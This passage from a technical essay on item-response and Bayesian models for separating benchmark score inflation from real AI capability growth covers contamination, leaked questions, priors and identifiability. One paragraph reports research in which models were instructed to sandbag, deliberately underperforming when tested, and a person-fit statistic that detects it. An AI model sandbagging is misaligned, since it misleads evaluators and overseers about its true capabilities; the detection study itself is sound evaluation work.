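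The formula requires a value for s. With only one score per pair, the analyst has to get s from another source, such as repeated runs or the number of questions. On a 100-question benchmark, a model with a score of 50% has a standard error of about 0.2 logits from the selection of questions alone. A larger gap might reflect inflation, but it could just as well reflect unusual strength on that benchmark or a different test setup.

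The prior also makes it hard to detect inflation that a model has on every benchmark. If a model has 0.5 logits of inflation on each one, the model's scores can be fitted with many values of δ_mb that are all far from zero, or with one higher value of θ_m. The prior penalizes the first option. An index with a flat prior on capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), does not penalize the second, so nearly all the shared inflation will go into the capability estimate.

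Hardy and colleagues fitted something close to this form to individual answers. In their bifactor model, each answer depends on a general factor for the AI model and a second factor specific to that model and benchmark. They compared six structures by how well each ranked right answers above wrong ones in held-out data, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bifactor model scored 0.95, and a single general factor scored 0.90. Allowing the specific factors to be correlated improved the fit slightly but lowered the held-out score to 0.77, a typical sign of overfitting. The specific factors have a mean of zero and include real specialist skill, so they are not estimates of inflation. The results do show that benchmark-specific terms can improve predictions and that an overly flexible model can make them worse.

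Educational testing has a closely related idea called differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF if people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A simple version adds one term to the item response curve:

logit P(correct) = a_i(θ_m − d_i) + γ_i G_m

G_m is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and γ_i is the first group's advantage on question i. For contamination, the groups might be AI models trained before and after the question became public.

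Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis needs some questions that are fair to both groups. If the later models had the same advantage on every question, and all slopes were equal, the advantage would look like higher ability and no question would appear unfair. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that ability estimates are not automatically comparable between populations, and lists invariance across groups of respondents among the required conditions.

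*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a large worked example with an explicit δ, though its subject is answer bias rather than contamination. The researchers analyzed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 BBH questions. On a task where the correct answer was "Yes" for 122 questions and "No" for 128, one model got all the "Yes" questions right and all the "No" questions wrong, as if it had answered "Yes" every time. The researchers therefore gave each model a separate term for each kind of correct answer, alongside terms for the model's overall performance, the question's easiness and how well the model and question match.

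These terms shifted some models' rankings by hundreds of places. A small Phi model and a much larger DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers, but their average answer terms were +0.84 and −1.30 logits, respectively. When Luo and colleagues removed those terms from the scores, Phi fell from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

The new ranking is not necessarily better. In a separate test of 17 models, the researchers compared rankings based on answer letters with a ranking based on the full text of the answers, which should be less sensitive to a bias toward "A" or "C". Fitting and removing the letter terms reduced the rank correlation with the text ranking from 0.98 to 0.88. The text ranking is not a gold standard, but the drop shows why scores corrected by subtracting an estimated inflation term need to be checked against a separate measurement before publication.

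### A separate curve for questions the model has seen

A leak affects particular questions, so the most literal inflation term works at that level. It uses the ordinary response curve for new questions and a different one for questions that the AI model has memorized:

P(correct) = (1 − z_mi) σ(a_i(θ_m − d_i)) + z_mi q

Here z_mi is 1 if model m has memorized question i and 0 otherwise, and q is the chance of a right answer on a memorized question. If the model has memorized a share π of a benchmark, and those questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its expected score rises from p to (1 − π)p + πq.

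The precedent is a model of cheating in exams. Shu's 2010 dissertation, *Detecting Test Cheating Using a Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model*, proposed it for examinees who saw some of the questions in advance. Shu, Henson and Luecht (2013) published it in a journal as *Using Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model to Detect Test Cheating*. The model gives each examinee a true ability and a second, higher ability. A gate switches to the higher ability only when the examinee is a cheater and the question had leaked. The gap between the two abilities measures how much the cheating helped, and the true ability excludes that help.

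A 2002 model assumed that cheaters always answer leaked questions correctly. Shu objects that even a good cheater may remember the answers imperfectly. The same is probably true of AI models, which may have seen a question only once among trillions of words, so q should be estimated rather than fixed at 1.

The gated model depends on knowing which questions leaked. *Advancing test security* notes that most detection methods also need a list of leaked questions and perform significantly worse if it is wrong or incomplete. It proposes a version that also uses response times and looks for cheaters and leaked questions simultaneously. Outsiders rarely have such a list for an AI model, since most developers do not publish their training data. Contamination detectors could supply probabilities for z_mi instead.

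Without that kind of help, the answers alone are weak evidence of memorization. Suppose an AI model has memorized 10% of the questions on a benchmark and gets 95% of those right. If it correctly answers a question on which it would normally have a 5% chance, the probability that it had memorized the question rises from 10% to 68%. If its normal chance was 90%, the probability rises only to 10.5%. Leaks are therefore easiest to detect on hard questions, and become harder to detect as models improve.

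Some recent work flags suspicious answer patterns without trying to correct the score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's answers are, given its estimated ability. The researchers instructed models to sandbag, meaning to behave differently because they were being tested. When the instruction applied to only some of the questions, the statistic detected at least 80% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%. The statistic is much less useful when a model behaves the same way on every question, and in that case the researchers compare the model with its own past results. Person-fit could miss a leak of a whole test for the same reason. Shu notes that such statistics also lose power when a large share of the examinees are cheating, which could easily happen with a popular public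 benchmark.

Another partial remedy is to give contaminated questions less weight, as Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. Their method has no term for contamination, but it gives more weight to questions with steep slopes. A question that nearly every model has memorized no longer separates strong models from weak ones, so its slope and weight will both be low.

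Weighting questions by their estimated slope helps with inflation that all models share, but such inflation has little effect on the growth rate. If only the newest and strongest models have seen a question, it separates them sharply from the older ones. Its estimated slope then rises, so the method gives the question more weight.

### Capability units, logits or percentage points

The scale used for inflation determines what "the same inflation" means for a weak model and a strong one. In capability units, inflation is treated as extra capability that the AI model has on one benchmark, so the equation becomes a_b(θ_m + κ_mb − D_b), and δ_mb = a_bκ_mb. On the ECI's scale, a boost of 5 points adds 0.4 logits on WeirdML but 1.05 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. This form suits targeted training, which can make a model perform like a better one on a familiar format. The second ability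 in the gated model works the same way.

Inflation in percentage points is easy to explain, but it can push a score above 100%, as when 10 points are added to 95%. A logit term avoids this because the gain in points shrinks as the score approaches 100%. A leak of a fixed share of questions also raises high scores less, but the gain follows a different pattern. The next table compares the logit term with the leak, assuming the model answers every leaked question correctly and leaked questions are of typical difficulty.

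| Score without inflation | With δ = 0.5 logits | With 10% of questions leaked | Size of the leak's effect in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 19% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 91% | 0.12 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 0.11 |

Adding half a logit raises a 50% score by 12 percentage points but a 99% score by less than half a point. The leak adds 0.75 logits to a weak model's score but only 0.11 to the score of a model that would have answered nearly every question correctly without it.

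Memorization can hide growth in capability even when the memorized share of the test stays the same. Suppose that an early model would score 10% without inflation and a later one 50%, a true gain of 2.2 logits. If both have memorized the same tenth of the test, they score 19% and 55%, and the gain appears to be 1.65 logits, a quarter less than the true gain. An analyst who assumed constant inflation in logits would miss this, because the memorized items add about 0.75 logits to the early model's score but only 0.2 to the later one's.

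Guessing causes a similar distortion on multiple-choice tests. Kearns deals with it by replacing the usual logit with log[(p − c)/(1 − p)], where c is the score expected from guessing. With four options, c is 25%, and the midpoint of the scale moves from 50% to 62.5%. Without a correction for guessing, lucky answers from weak models can look like inflation.

### Whether inflation can be negative

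Because inflation is defined as an excess, an analyst might restrict δ_mb to positive values. A common choice is the half-normal prior, the right-hand half of a bell curve centered on zero. Unlike a normal prior centered on zero, it reflects the belief that contamination raises scores. With a scale of 0.5 logits, the expected inflation is 0.4 logits before the analyst has seen any scores.

Scores can also fall below the curve, for example when a model uses the wrong answer format, refuses some questions or runs into broken tests. If δ_mb can only be positive, the fit has to either treat these shortfalls as noise or lower the model's estimated capability, which makes its scores on other benchmarks seem inflated.

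A positive-only term also gives a positive inflation estimate when there is no inflation. With the same half-normal prior and noise of 0.3 logits, a score exactly on the curve gives an estimated inflation of 0.2 logits. With noise of 0.1, the estimate is 0.08. Noisier scores therefore receive larger corrections. If newer benchmarks have fewer questions, as many expensive agent tests do, the method will subtract more from recent models' scores and make growth look slower than it was.

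A possible compromise is to use two terms:

logit(score_mb) = a_b(θ_m − D_b) + u_mb + δ_mb + noise

The term u_mb can be positive or negative and represents particular strengths and weaknesses, while δ_mb is never negative and represents inflation. This is closer to how scores probably arise. But with only one score per model-benchmark pair, how a positive residual is split between the two terms depends only on the priors, so the equation is of little use without more data on at least some benchmarks.

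### A little everywhere or a lot in a few places

Under a normal or half-normal prior, most scores have some inflation and very large values are rare. This fits cases where every developer does a moderate amount of targeted training. Leaks may instead have no effect on most scores and a large effect on a few.

A spike-and-slab prior describes the second pattern. With some probability, such as 90%, δ_mb is exactly zero (the spike), and otherwise it comes from a wide distribution (the slab). The next table compares this with a normal prior of the same overall variance. The slab is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the noise is 0.4 logits, and capability and difficulty are known. All the numbers are illustrative.

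| Residual | Estimated δ, normal prior | Estimated δ, spike-and-slab prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 logits | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 2 logits | 1.17 | 1.87 |

With the normal prior, the model attributes 58% of any residual to inflation, whatever its size, whereas with the spike-and-slab prior it attributes a small residual to noise and nearly all of a large one to inflation.

The horseshoe prior behaves similarly without a yes-or-no switch. It draws each δ_mb from a normal distribution with its own standard deviation, λ_mbτ. All scores share τ, while each λ_mb comes from a half-Cauchy distribution, which peaks at zero and has a very long tail. Most terms therefore end up close to zero, but a few can be large. Both priors have positive-only versions.

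Sparse and normal priors each fail when inflation follows the pattern the other assumes. If every model gains 0.2 logits on every test released before its training, a sparse prior will shrink these small inflation terms to near zero and leave the gains in the capability estimates. If one model has memorized a whole benchmark, a normal prior will remove only part of the inflation, and the outlier will increase τ_b, so clean models on the same benchmark will also receive larger corrections.

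With so few AI models, even routine priors have a visible effect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On the AdvBench benchmark, the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 28% of that steepness in the other without priors, compared with 68% with mild priors on the question parameters. Analysts have much less data for estimating an inflation term, often a single score, than for estimating a question's slope, so they should fit the model with at least one dense and one sparse prior on the inflation terms and report the growth rate under each.

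## When inflation and capability growth can be told apart

Priors strongly affect the estimates from these models because scores alone often don't determine the amount of inflation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. When a model includes an inflation term, the rate of capability growth is usually not identifiable, and collecting more scores of the same kind doesn't help.

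### What capability and difficulty absorb

Assume for now that every benchmark has a slope of 1. Any pattern of inflation then splits into three parts:

δ_mb = η_m + β_b + ε_mb

Here η_m is AI model m's average inflation over all benchmarks, β_b is the extra inflation that every model has on benchmark b, and ε_mb is whatever remains for that particular pair. Without noise, the measurement equation becomes

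logit(score_mb) = (θ_m + η_m) − (D_b − β_b) + ε_mb

The scores depend only on the totals in brackets. The difficulty estimate absorbs β_b, which does not distort the estimated growth rate. The capability estimate absorbs η_m, so inflation common to all of a model's benchmarks cannot be told apart from capability using the scores, and any rise in this inflation is counted as capability growth.

Only ε_mb shows up in the residuals, and it averages to zero over each model's benchmarks. An analyst could therefore identify every suspicious score and still not know how much of the growth was real. Suppose a new model's gain over an uninflated older model is 0.6 logits larger on one benchmark than on another. Inflation of 0.6 logits on the first benchmark and 0 on the second would explain the difference, and would overstate the new model's capability by 0.3 logits on average. Inflation of 1.6 and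 1.0 would explain it equally well, but would overstate capability by 1.3 logits. A real strength in the kind of task the first benchmark tests would also explain the difference, with no inflation at all.

Allowing a free δ_mb for every model-benchmark pair makes things worse, since the model can then fit any scores with any growth rate. The analyst can choose any capabilities and difficulties, then set each δ_mb to the remaining gap. In the earlier example, three AI models released a year apart scored 27%, 62% and 88% on benchmark B, or −1, 0.5 and 2 in logits. With a difficulty of 1, zero growth fits perfectly if inflation is 0, 1.5 and 3. Growth of 2 units a year also fits perfectly if inflation is 0, −0.5 and −1.

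Esposito and Zhang's theoretical model has the same difficulty. It gives each AI system one bias value and one latent quality value, so a score provides information only about their sum. They hold this bias fixed when they show that scores become less precise as a benchmark loses validity.

### Growth and inflation on the same calendar

Inflation plausibly increases as a benchmark gets older, because its questions have had longer to spread and developers have had longer to train for it. The simplest version is a straight line. Let t_m be the release date of AI model m in years, r_b the publication date of benchmark b, and u_m the distance of the model above or below the capability trend:

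θ_m = g·t_m + u_m

δ_mb = λ(t_m − r_b)

The growth rate is g, and λ is the yearly rise in inflation. To keep the algebra short, the release date stands in for the end of training. Substituting both lines into the measurement equation gives

logit(score_mb) = (g + λ)t_m + u_m − (D_b + λr_b)

If g rises by any amount c, λ falls by c, and each difficulty D_b rises by c·r_b, both brackets keep their values and every predicted score stays the same. The scores therefore identify g + λ, but not g or λ separately.

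The next table shows a worked example with invented numbers for an AI model released in year 4 and a benchmark published in year 3. The model is exactly on the trend.

| | With inflation | Without inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate g | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Inflation rate λ | 0.15 | 0 |
| Difficulty of the benchmark | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| Capability in year 4 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| Inflation in year 4 | 0.15 | 0 |
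| Predicted logit | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both accounts predict a score of 44%. They imply different difficulties for the benchmark, but nobody can observe difficulty either. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.55 units a year sets inflation to zero, so it is in this sense an estimate of growth plus inflation.

Ho and colleagues fix the values for WinoGrande to set the zero and unit of their scale, but this does not remove the ambiguity. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, distinguish a normalization, which only picks a reference point and so cannot be false, from a restriction, which can be false. Setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 is a normalization, but setting λ to 0 is a restriction, and it is false if inflation is rising.

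The result holds even if capability does not grow linearly, because the capability values in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can absorb λt_m whatever the shape of the growth curve.

### The age-period-cohort problem

Demographers and epidemiologists have long struggled with the same algebra, in what is known as the age-period-cohort problem. A person's health or political views may depend on their age, the year of the survey (the period) and their year of birth (the cohort). But age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so a straight-line trend in one of the three can pass for trends in the other two. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, trace such analyses back to at least the 1860s and report still little agreement on how to do them.

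A benchmark's publication date corresponds to the birth year, an AI model's release date to the survey year, and the time between them to age. Newer benchmarks also tend to be harder, so let difficulty rise by d for each year of publication. In the example, d is 0.50 with inflation and 0.65 without it. An analyst can then make three comparisons:

| Comparison | Equivalent in population research | What it reveals | With inflation | Without inflation |
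|---|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark, models from successive years | Following one birth cohort as it ages | g + λ | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| One model, benchmarks from successive years | Comparing age groups in a single survey | d + λ | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Models from successive years, each on a benchmark of the same age | Comparing people of the same age in successive surveys | g − d | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The three comparisons cannot determine the three unknowns, because g − d equals (g + λ) − (d + λ) and so adds no information to the other two.

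An AI model may score much higher on old benchmarks than on new ones because it has seen the old tests, because benchmark authors deliberately make new tests harder, or both. People often informally cite the gap as proof of contamination, but the scores reflect only the sum of the two effects.

In *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research*, Rosenberg and Miranda-Filho (2024) accept this limit as intrinsic to observational studies. The period and cohort trends in cancer rates can't be estimated separately, so they work with the sum of the two, known as the net drift. For benchmarks, the net drift is g − d.

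In a hypothetical example from *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009), US voters become one percentage point more Democratic each year, each person becomes one point more Republican with every year of age, and each birth cohort is one point more Republican than the one before. The three trends cancel exactly, so surveys would show no change.

Only the straight-line parts of inflation and capability growth are ambiguous. Fosse and Winship point out that departures from a straight line are identifiable. If inflation depends only on a benchmark's age, we can tell from scores that capability growth sped up in 2024, but not how fast it was before or after. In that case, the increase in the ECI's growth rate from 6 to 14 points a year is better supported than either rate, unless the inflation trend also changed that year.

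Straight-line forecasts of scores also don't depend on the split between g and λ, because every split predicts the same future scores. A forecaster can therefore estimate when AI models will reach 90% on a particular benchmark without making an assumption about inflation, but needs one to estimate how capable those models will be.

### Priors that settle the split

Software often produces a growth rate even when the scores do not determine one. A hierarchical prior that pulls a group of effects toward zero leads to a unique answer. Luo and Hodges (2019) proved in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* that putting such a prior on one of the three groups of effects amounts to setting that group's linear trend to zero, though some researchers have concluded that the prior solves the age-period-cohort problem.

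They also fitted six versions of the model to the same survey answers about happiness from 54,674 Americans. In the three versions with a hierarchical prior on cohort effects, Americans had become less happy in the most recent decade, and cohorts differed little. In the other three, happiness had not changed between 1974 and 2014, but younger cohorts were less happy.

The same thing would happen with benchmarks, where the estimates would reflect the choice of prior and would not be findings about AI. An analyst who puts a zero-centered prior on the inflation at each benchmark age, and leaves capability and difficulty free, will estimate λ = 0 and g = 0.55. If the analyst instead puts that prior on the yearly capability effects, the estimates will be g = 0 and λ = 0.55.

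If g and λ have independent normal priors centered on zero, and difficulty is free, their posterior means divide the 0.55 in proportion to the prior variances. Equal variances give 0.275 to each. If the prior standard deviation for g is three times as large as the one for λ, growth gets 0.495 and inflation gets 0.055. More scores make the estimate of the total more precise but never change these proportions.

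The number of categories can affect how strongly a prior penalizes each trend. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* (Matsumoto and Kamrujjaman, 2025) compares three kinds of prior on artificial data with 10 age groups, 10 periods, and therefore 19 cohorts. By the paper's formula, a prior that shrinks all effects equally penalizes the cohort trend almost seven times as heavily as the period trend, only because there are more cohorts. A random-walk prior, which shrinks the steps between neighboring groups, lowers this ratio to two. This prior did best in simulations where purely linear trends were unlikely. When the researchers generated the linear and nonlinear parts at random, none of the priors recovered the true trends.

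Something other than the scores therefore has to settle the split. The table lists the main candidates and the assumption that comes with each.

| Extra information | What it makes possible | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI models trained before publication | Comparing gains before and after a benchmark became public | These models had no other route to the answers |
| A clean anchor | Reading g from the trend on the anchor | Inflation on the anchor does not change |
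| Sparse inflation | Using the majority of benchmarks as the anchor | More than half are clean |
| Fresh replicas | Measuring inflation directly | The difficulty gap between replica and original is stable |
| Controlled exposure | Estimating what a leak does to scores | The effect is the same in commercial training |
| A known shape for inflation | Separating a curve from a straight line | The shape has no unknown straight-line part |

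Without any of these, bounding the plausible size of λ still bounds g, which is the idea behind *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*.

### AI models older than the benchmark

The straight-line formula has an obvious flaw. If an AI model came out before the benchmark, t_m − r_b is negative, and so is its inflation. It makes more sense for inflation to start at publication:

δ_mb = λ·max(0, t_m − r_b)

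This kink makes the two accounts predict different scores. In the account with inflation, a model released in year 2, a year before the benchmark in the example, has a capability of 0.80 and the benchmark has a difficulty of 2.00, so the predicted logit is −1.20 and the score is 23.1%. In the account without inflation, capability is 1.10 and difficulty is 2.45, so the logit is −1.35 and the score is 20.6%.

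The gap is 2.6 percentage points. On a benchmark with 200 questions, the standard error of a score in this range is 2.9 points, so one result would not be enough to tell inflation from capability growth. The benchmark would need about 1,000 questions for the gap to be twice the standard error.

A single model is also poor evidence because it may be above or below the trend. A second benchmark solves this. Suppose an older one has been public since year 0, and compare how much models gain between years 2 and 4 on each:

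| | Older benchmark (year 0) | Newer benchmark (year 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with inflation | 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10 | 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95 |
| Gain without inflation | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With inflation, the later model gains 0.15 logits more on the older benchmark, because inflation on the newer one had only a year to build up. The two models' capabilities cancel out of this comparison, so it works even if capability growth was irregular. But the comparison uses four noisy scores, so with 200 questions per benchmark its standard error is about 0.3 logits. Raising the effect to two standard errors would take around 17 independent comparisons. That is feasible with hundreds of AI models, if enough of the older ones have scores on newer benchmarks.

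Inflation and capability growth are harder to tell apart in practice for two reasons. First, an older benchmark with a slope of 1.16 instead of 1 would produce the same difference without any inflation, so the analyst also needs enough models to estimate the slopes well. Second, early models often score close to zero on later benchmarks, where small shifts are hard to detect. At a score of 2%, a shift of 0.15 logits is only 0.3 percentage points.

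The method also assumes that an AI model trained before a benchmark was published had no access to the answers. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. It distinguishes five routes by which answers can reach a model: the test items, the documents that the items came from, later events that revealed the answer, familiar question patterns, and searches during the test itself. An early training cutoff mainly blocks the first. If a medical benchmark is based on published case reports, an AI model may have trained on those reports years before the benchmark existed. A model with web access can also look up a benchmark that came out after its training ended.

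If old source documents raised every model's score by the same amount, they would do no harm, because the difficulty estimate would absorb the increase. Web search is more of a problem if only recent models use it well. Outsiders can rarely check for these effects. Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents and found none that addressed all five routes.

### Anchors and relative bias

If one benchmark is known to be free of inflation, growth and inflation are easy to separate. The trend on that benchmark is the growth rate, g, and any extra trend on another benchmark is inflation. But if a benchmark is wrongly assumed to be free of inflation, its inflation trend is counted as growth. If its inflation rises by 0.1 logits a year, the estimate of growth is too high by that amount, and the estimates of inflation on all the other benchmarks are too low by the same amount.

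Private tests are natural anchors, but Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test private only prevents models from training on the test items themselves. A model may still have trained on the source documents or on thousands of similar questions.

Without a known anchor, bias can be measured only in relative terms. *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2014) makes this precise for educational testing. Answers identify only how much harder one question is than another, not the difficulty of either question, so Bechger and Maris define bias for pairs of questions and test whether the difficulty gap within a pair differs between two groups of people.

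An invented example in the 2010 report by Bechger and colleagues shows why this matters. Pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school answer the same three arithmetic questions. Question 1 is a plain subtraction, 365 − 277, and question 2 requires knowing the order of operations. Relative to questions 2 and 3, question 1 is 1.5 logits harder for the secondary pupils than for the primary pupils.

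One way to link the groups is to anchor on questions 2 and 3, because they are the majority. Another is to anchor on question 1, because both groups should find a plain subtraction easy and some primary pupils haven't mastered the order of operations. Both choices fit the answers equally well, but for the same pass mark, about half of the secondary pupils pass under one choice and about 10% under the other.

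The same example applies to benchmarks. Suppose newer AI models have gained 1.5 logits more on benchmarks 2 and 3 than on benchmark 1. Either benchmarks 2 and 3 are inflated or the newer models are unusually weak on benchmark 1, and the two explanations imply capability gains that differ by 1.5 logits. Equal inflation on all three would again be undetectable, even with the test for pairs.

Later methods try to work without a known anchor. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, show that a single number, c, describes the ambiguity. Adding c to the ability gap between the groups and subtracting a_j·c from the bias of each question j, where a_j is the question's slope, leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. Knowing one clean question is enough to fix c. When no clean question is known, they choose the c that minimizes the sum of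 the absolute biases. With equal slopes, this gives the right answer whenever more than half of the questions are clean.

The condition can fail badly. In the next table, an analyst compares older AI models with newer ones on ten benchmarks with equal slopes. The newer models have 1 logit of inflation on some benchmarks and none on the others.

| Inflated benchmarks | Sum of absolute biases at c = 0 (the truth) | Sum at c = 1 | Result |
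|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 2 | 8 | Correct |
| 6 of 10 | 6 | 4 | Capability gain 1 logit too large |

In the second case, the method treats the six inflated benchmarks as clean and the newer models as underperforming on the other four. When the slopes are equal, it in effect assumes the median benchmark has no inflation. If every benchmark has some, the estimated capability gain is too high by the median inflation. The method's confidence intervals don't account for this error, because they are valid only if the condition holds.

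In educational testing, it is often reasonable to assume a clean majority, since experts review the questions and can remove the few unfair ones. But the assumption can fail. Bechger and colleagues compared 12-year-olds who took 15 questions from an IQ test on a computer with others who took them on paper. The questions seemed to form three clusters of 7, 5 and 3, with stable relative difficulties inside each cluster, so no cluster contained a majority of the questions. The assumption is less reasonable for public AI benchmarks, because the same web crawls and commercial incentives affect most of them.

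Analysts of AI scores often don't know which models had access to a leaked test. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) covers the case where both the groups and the clean questions are unknown. Such methods usually use a penalty that sets most bias terms to exactly zero, so they still need most questions to be clean.

### Replicas, controlled exposure and the shape of inflation

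Fresh replicas avoid the need for a clean majority. If an AI model takes both a benchmark and a new test of the same difficulty, the difference between its scores in logits estimates δ_mb. The difficulties don't have to match exactly to measure growth. A replica that is 0.3 logits too hard makes every model's inflation look 0.3 too high, but this error cancels when the analyst compares inflation between models. It does not cancel if the replica is harder only for some models, for instance because older models handle its format poorly.

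An experiment can show what caused the inflation that a replica measures. *LeakScale* (2026) describes a design that exposes AI models to some families of questions and withholds others, in balanced and complementary assignments, so that the difference between exposed and withheld questions estimates the causal effect of exposure. Across 589,824 answers, the effect extended beyond questions with exactly the same wording and varied across experimental conditions. That variation makes it risky to apply one estimate to all commercial models, because their developers may have trained them on a leaked question once or many times, in unknown forms.

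The shape of the inflation curve can also help. If inflation rises quickly after publication and then levels off, an analyst can identify the bend and, if the exact formula is known, use it to work out the rest of the curve. This doesn't work if the formula also allows an unknown straight-line part, because a change in that line can be offset by a change in estimated growth, as before.

Unequal slopes can also separate capability growth from inflation, though identification that relies on the model's formula can be fragile. Suppose two benchmarks have known slopes of 1 and 2, capability growth g is 0.40 a year, and inflation adds 0.15 logits a year to both. Scores then rise by 0.55 logits a year on the first benchmark and 0.95 on the second. The difference, 0.40, equals g because doubling the slope doubles the effect of capability but doesn't change inflation.

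Now suppose that inflation works like extra capability, so it also doubles when the slope doubles. The yearly gains are then 0.55 and 1.10, and the same calculation gives g = 0.55 and no inflation, although true growth is still 0.40. The result depends on whether inflation is constant in logits or in capability units, which few analysts would claim to know.

Assumptions about capability, like assumptions about inflation, can separate the two. Kearns uses model size as outside information. If size completely determined capability, any score gain at constant size would have to be inflation. But gains from better training would then count as inflation too.

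### A four-axis index with too few scores

A September 2026 Bayesian extension of the ECI shows how easily a fit can have too little data, even without an inflation term. It estimates four abilities for each AI model instead of one, and it includes groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. Only 6% of the possible scores are available, about six per test-taker.

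Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes, so the researchers added two priors about order. The first requires domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee at least as good as its members. Under the second, each new release in a family of AI models is expected to improve on the last, and by more if more time has passed. The first prior alone still left two sets of axes. With both, all ten runs agreed on the axes, but four of them placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI models differently on the axis for agentic tasks. The two solutions fit the scores equally well, but their forecasts of when AI overtakes various groups of people differ by months to years.

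The priors improved predictions of scores that the researchers left out of the fit, which is a good reason to use them. But this kind of check cannot validate a split between growth and inflation, because every split predicts the same scores.

The prior on model families would need particular care in an index with an inflation term. Under this prior, capability is expected to rise with release date, but scores can't separate that trend from inflation. The prior would therefore help determine how much of g + λ counts as growth. Repeated runs would not reveal the problem. Here the researchers at least had a warning, because four runs gave different results from the rest, but with g and λ the prior could produce the same split in every run. A better check is to change the prior and see whether the estimated growth rate changes.

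One of the four axes, which the researchers call "Legacy QA", is hard to interpret. It consists mainly of older question-answering tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA. It may represent a real skill at short factual and common-sense questions, but it may also be partly inflation, because these tests have been public for years and a statistical model with several axes can easily represent inflation shared by a group of benchmarks as a separate axis.

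Missing data are a third possibility. The eight benchmarks that define the axis most clearly have no scores from any AI model released after mid-2024, and most of the models tested on them already scored around 90%. The researchers regard the human lead on this axis as an artifact, leave the axis out of their forecasts and suggest running the old tests on current models. This would fill the gap, but a high score on a test that has been online for years could come from skill or from inflation. Running fresh replicas alongside the old tests would help to distinguish the two.

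## Inflation that depends on benchmark age and training cutoff

As people copy a public benchmark's questions, discuss them and post solutions, inflation should rise with exposure, the time from the benchmark's publication to the end of a model's training:

e_mb = max(0, c_m − r_b)

Here c_m is the training cutoff of model m, the date when its training data end, and r_b is the publication date of benchmark b. An inflation term based on exposure needs only one or two unknowns, instead of a separate value for every score. It also implies that a model should do unexpectedly well on questions that were public before its cutoff but not on later ones, which can be tested.

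### Three exposure curves

The curves below are proposals with illustrative numbers. Each reaches about 0.6 logits after four years. The last two columns show how much each curve would add to the estimated yearly growth rate if every slope is 1 and the first model finished training just before publication.

| Curve | δ_mb | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Added growth, one benchmark for 4 years | Added growth, new benchmark after 2 years |
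|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.6 if e_mb > 0, otherwise 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Straight line | 0.15 e_mb | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Leveling off | 0.6(1 − exp(−e_mb)) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

If inflation is a step, the first model trained after publication looks 0.6 logits better than it is, but estimated growth from then on is correct. If inflation is a straight line, it adds the same amount to estimated growth every year, so it is hard to tell from real growth. The third curve levels off, adding 0.38 logits in the first year and only 0.02 in the fourth.

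Frequently replacing benchmarks does not remove the bias. In the last column, one benchmark measures the gain from year 0 to year 2, a new one measures the gain from year 2 to year 4, and the year-2 model takes both. That model's inflation on the old benchmark counts as growth in the first period. It has no inflation on the new benchmark, so the year-4 model's inflation there counts as growth in the second. With a step, the total bias is 1.2 logits in four years, twice as much as with a single benchmark. The effect would be smaller in a real index, where many models take both old and new tests.

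There is some experimental evidence that the inflation curve levels off. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalyzed results from Hubble, a set of language models whose developers inserted test questions into the training data a known number of times. In the 8-billion-parameter version, one copy raised accuracy by 1 percentage point, 4 copies by 7.5, 16 by 21, 64 by 38 and 256 by 40. The last fourfold increase added only 2 points, though part of the leveling may be because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The experiment varied the number of copies rather than the benchmark's age, so if copies of a real benchmark spread slowly at first, its inflation will start more slowly over time than this curve suggests.

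Exposure may reduce a question's power to separate strong AI systems from weak ones, as well as affect the level of scores. Esposito and Zhang's theoretical model multiplies this power by 1 − z, where z is the question's exposure on a scale from 0 to 1. The slope a_b would then fall as a benchmark ages, and a curve for δ_mb alone would miss part of the change.

### The AIME 2025 shift test

One published test looks for an abrupt change in scores on AIME 2025, a US high-school mathematics competition. The competition had two exams of 15 problems each, held on February 6 and 12, 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents.

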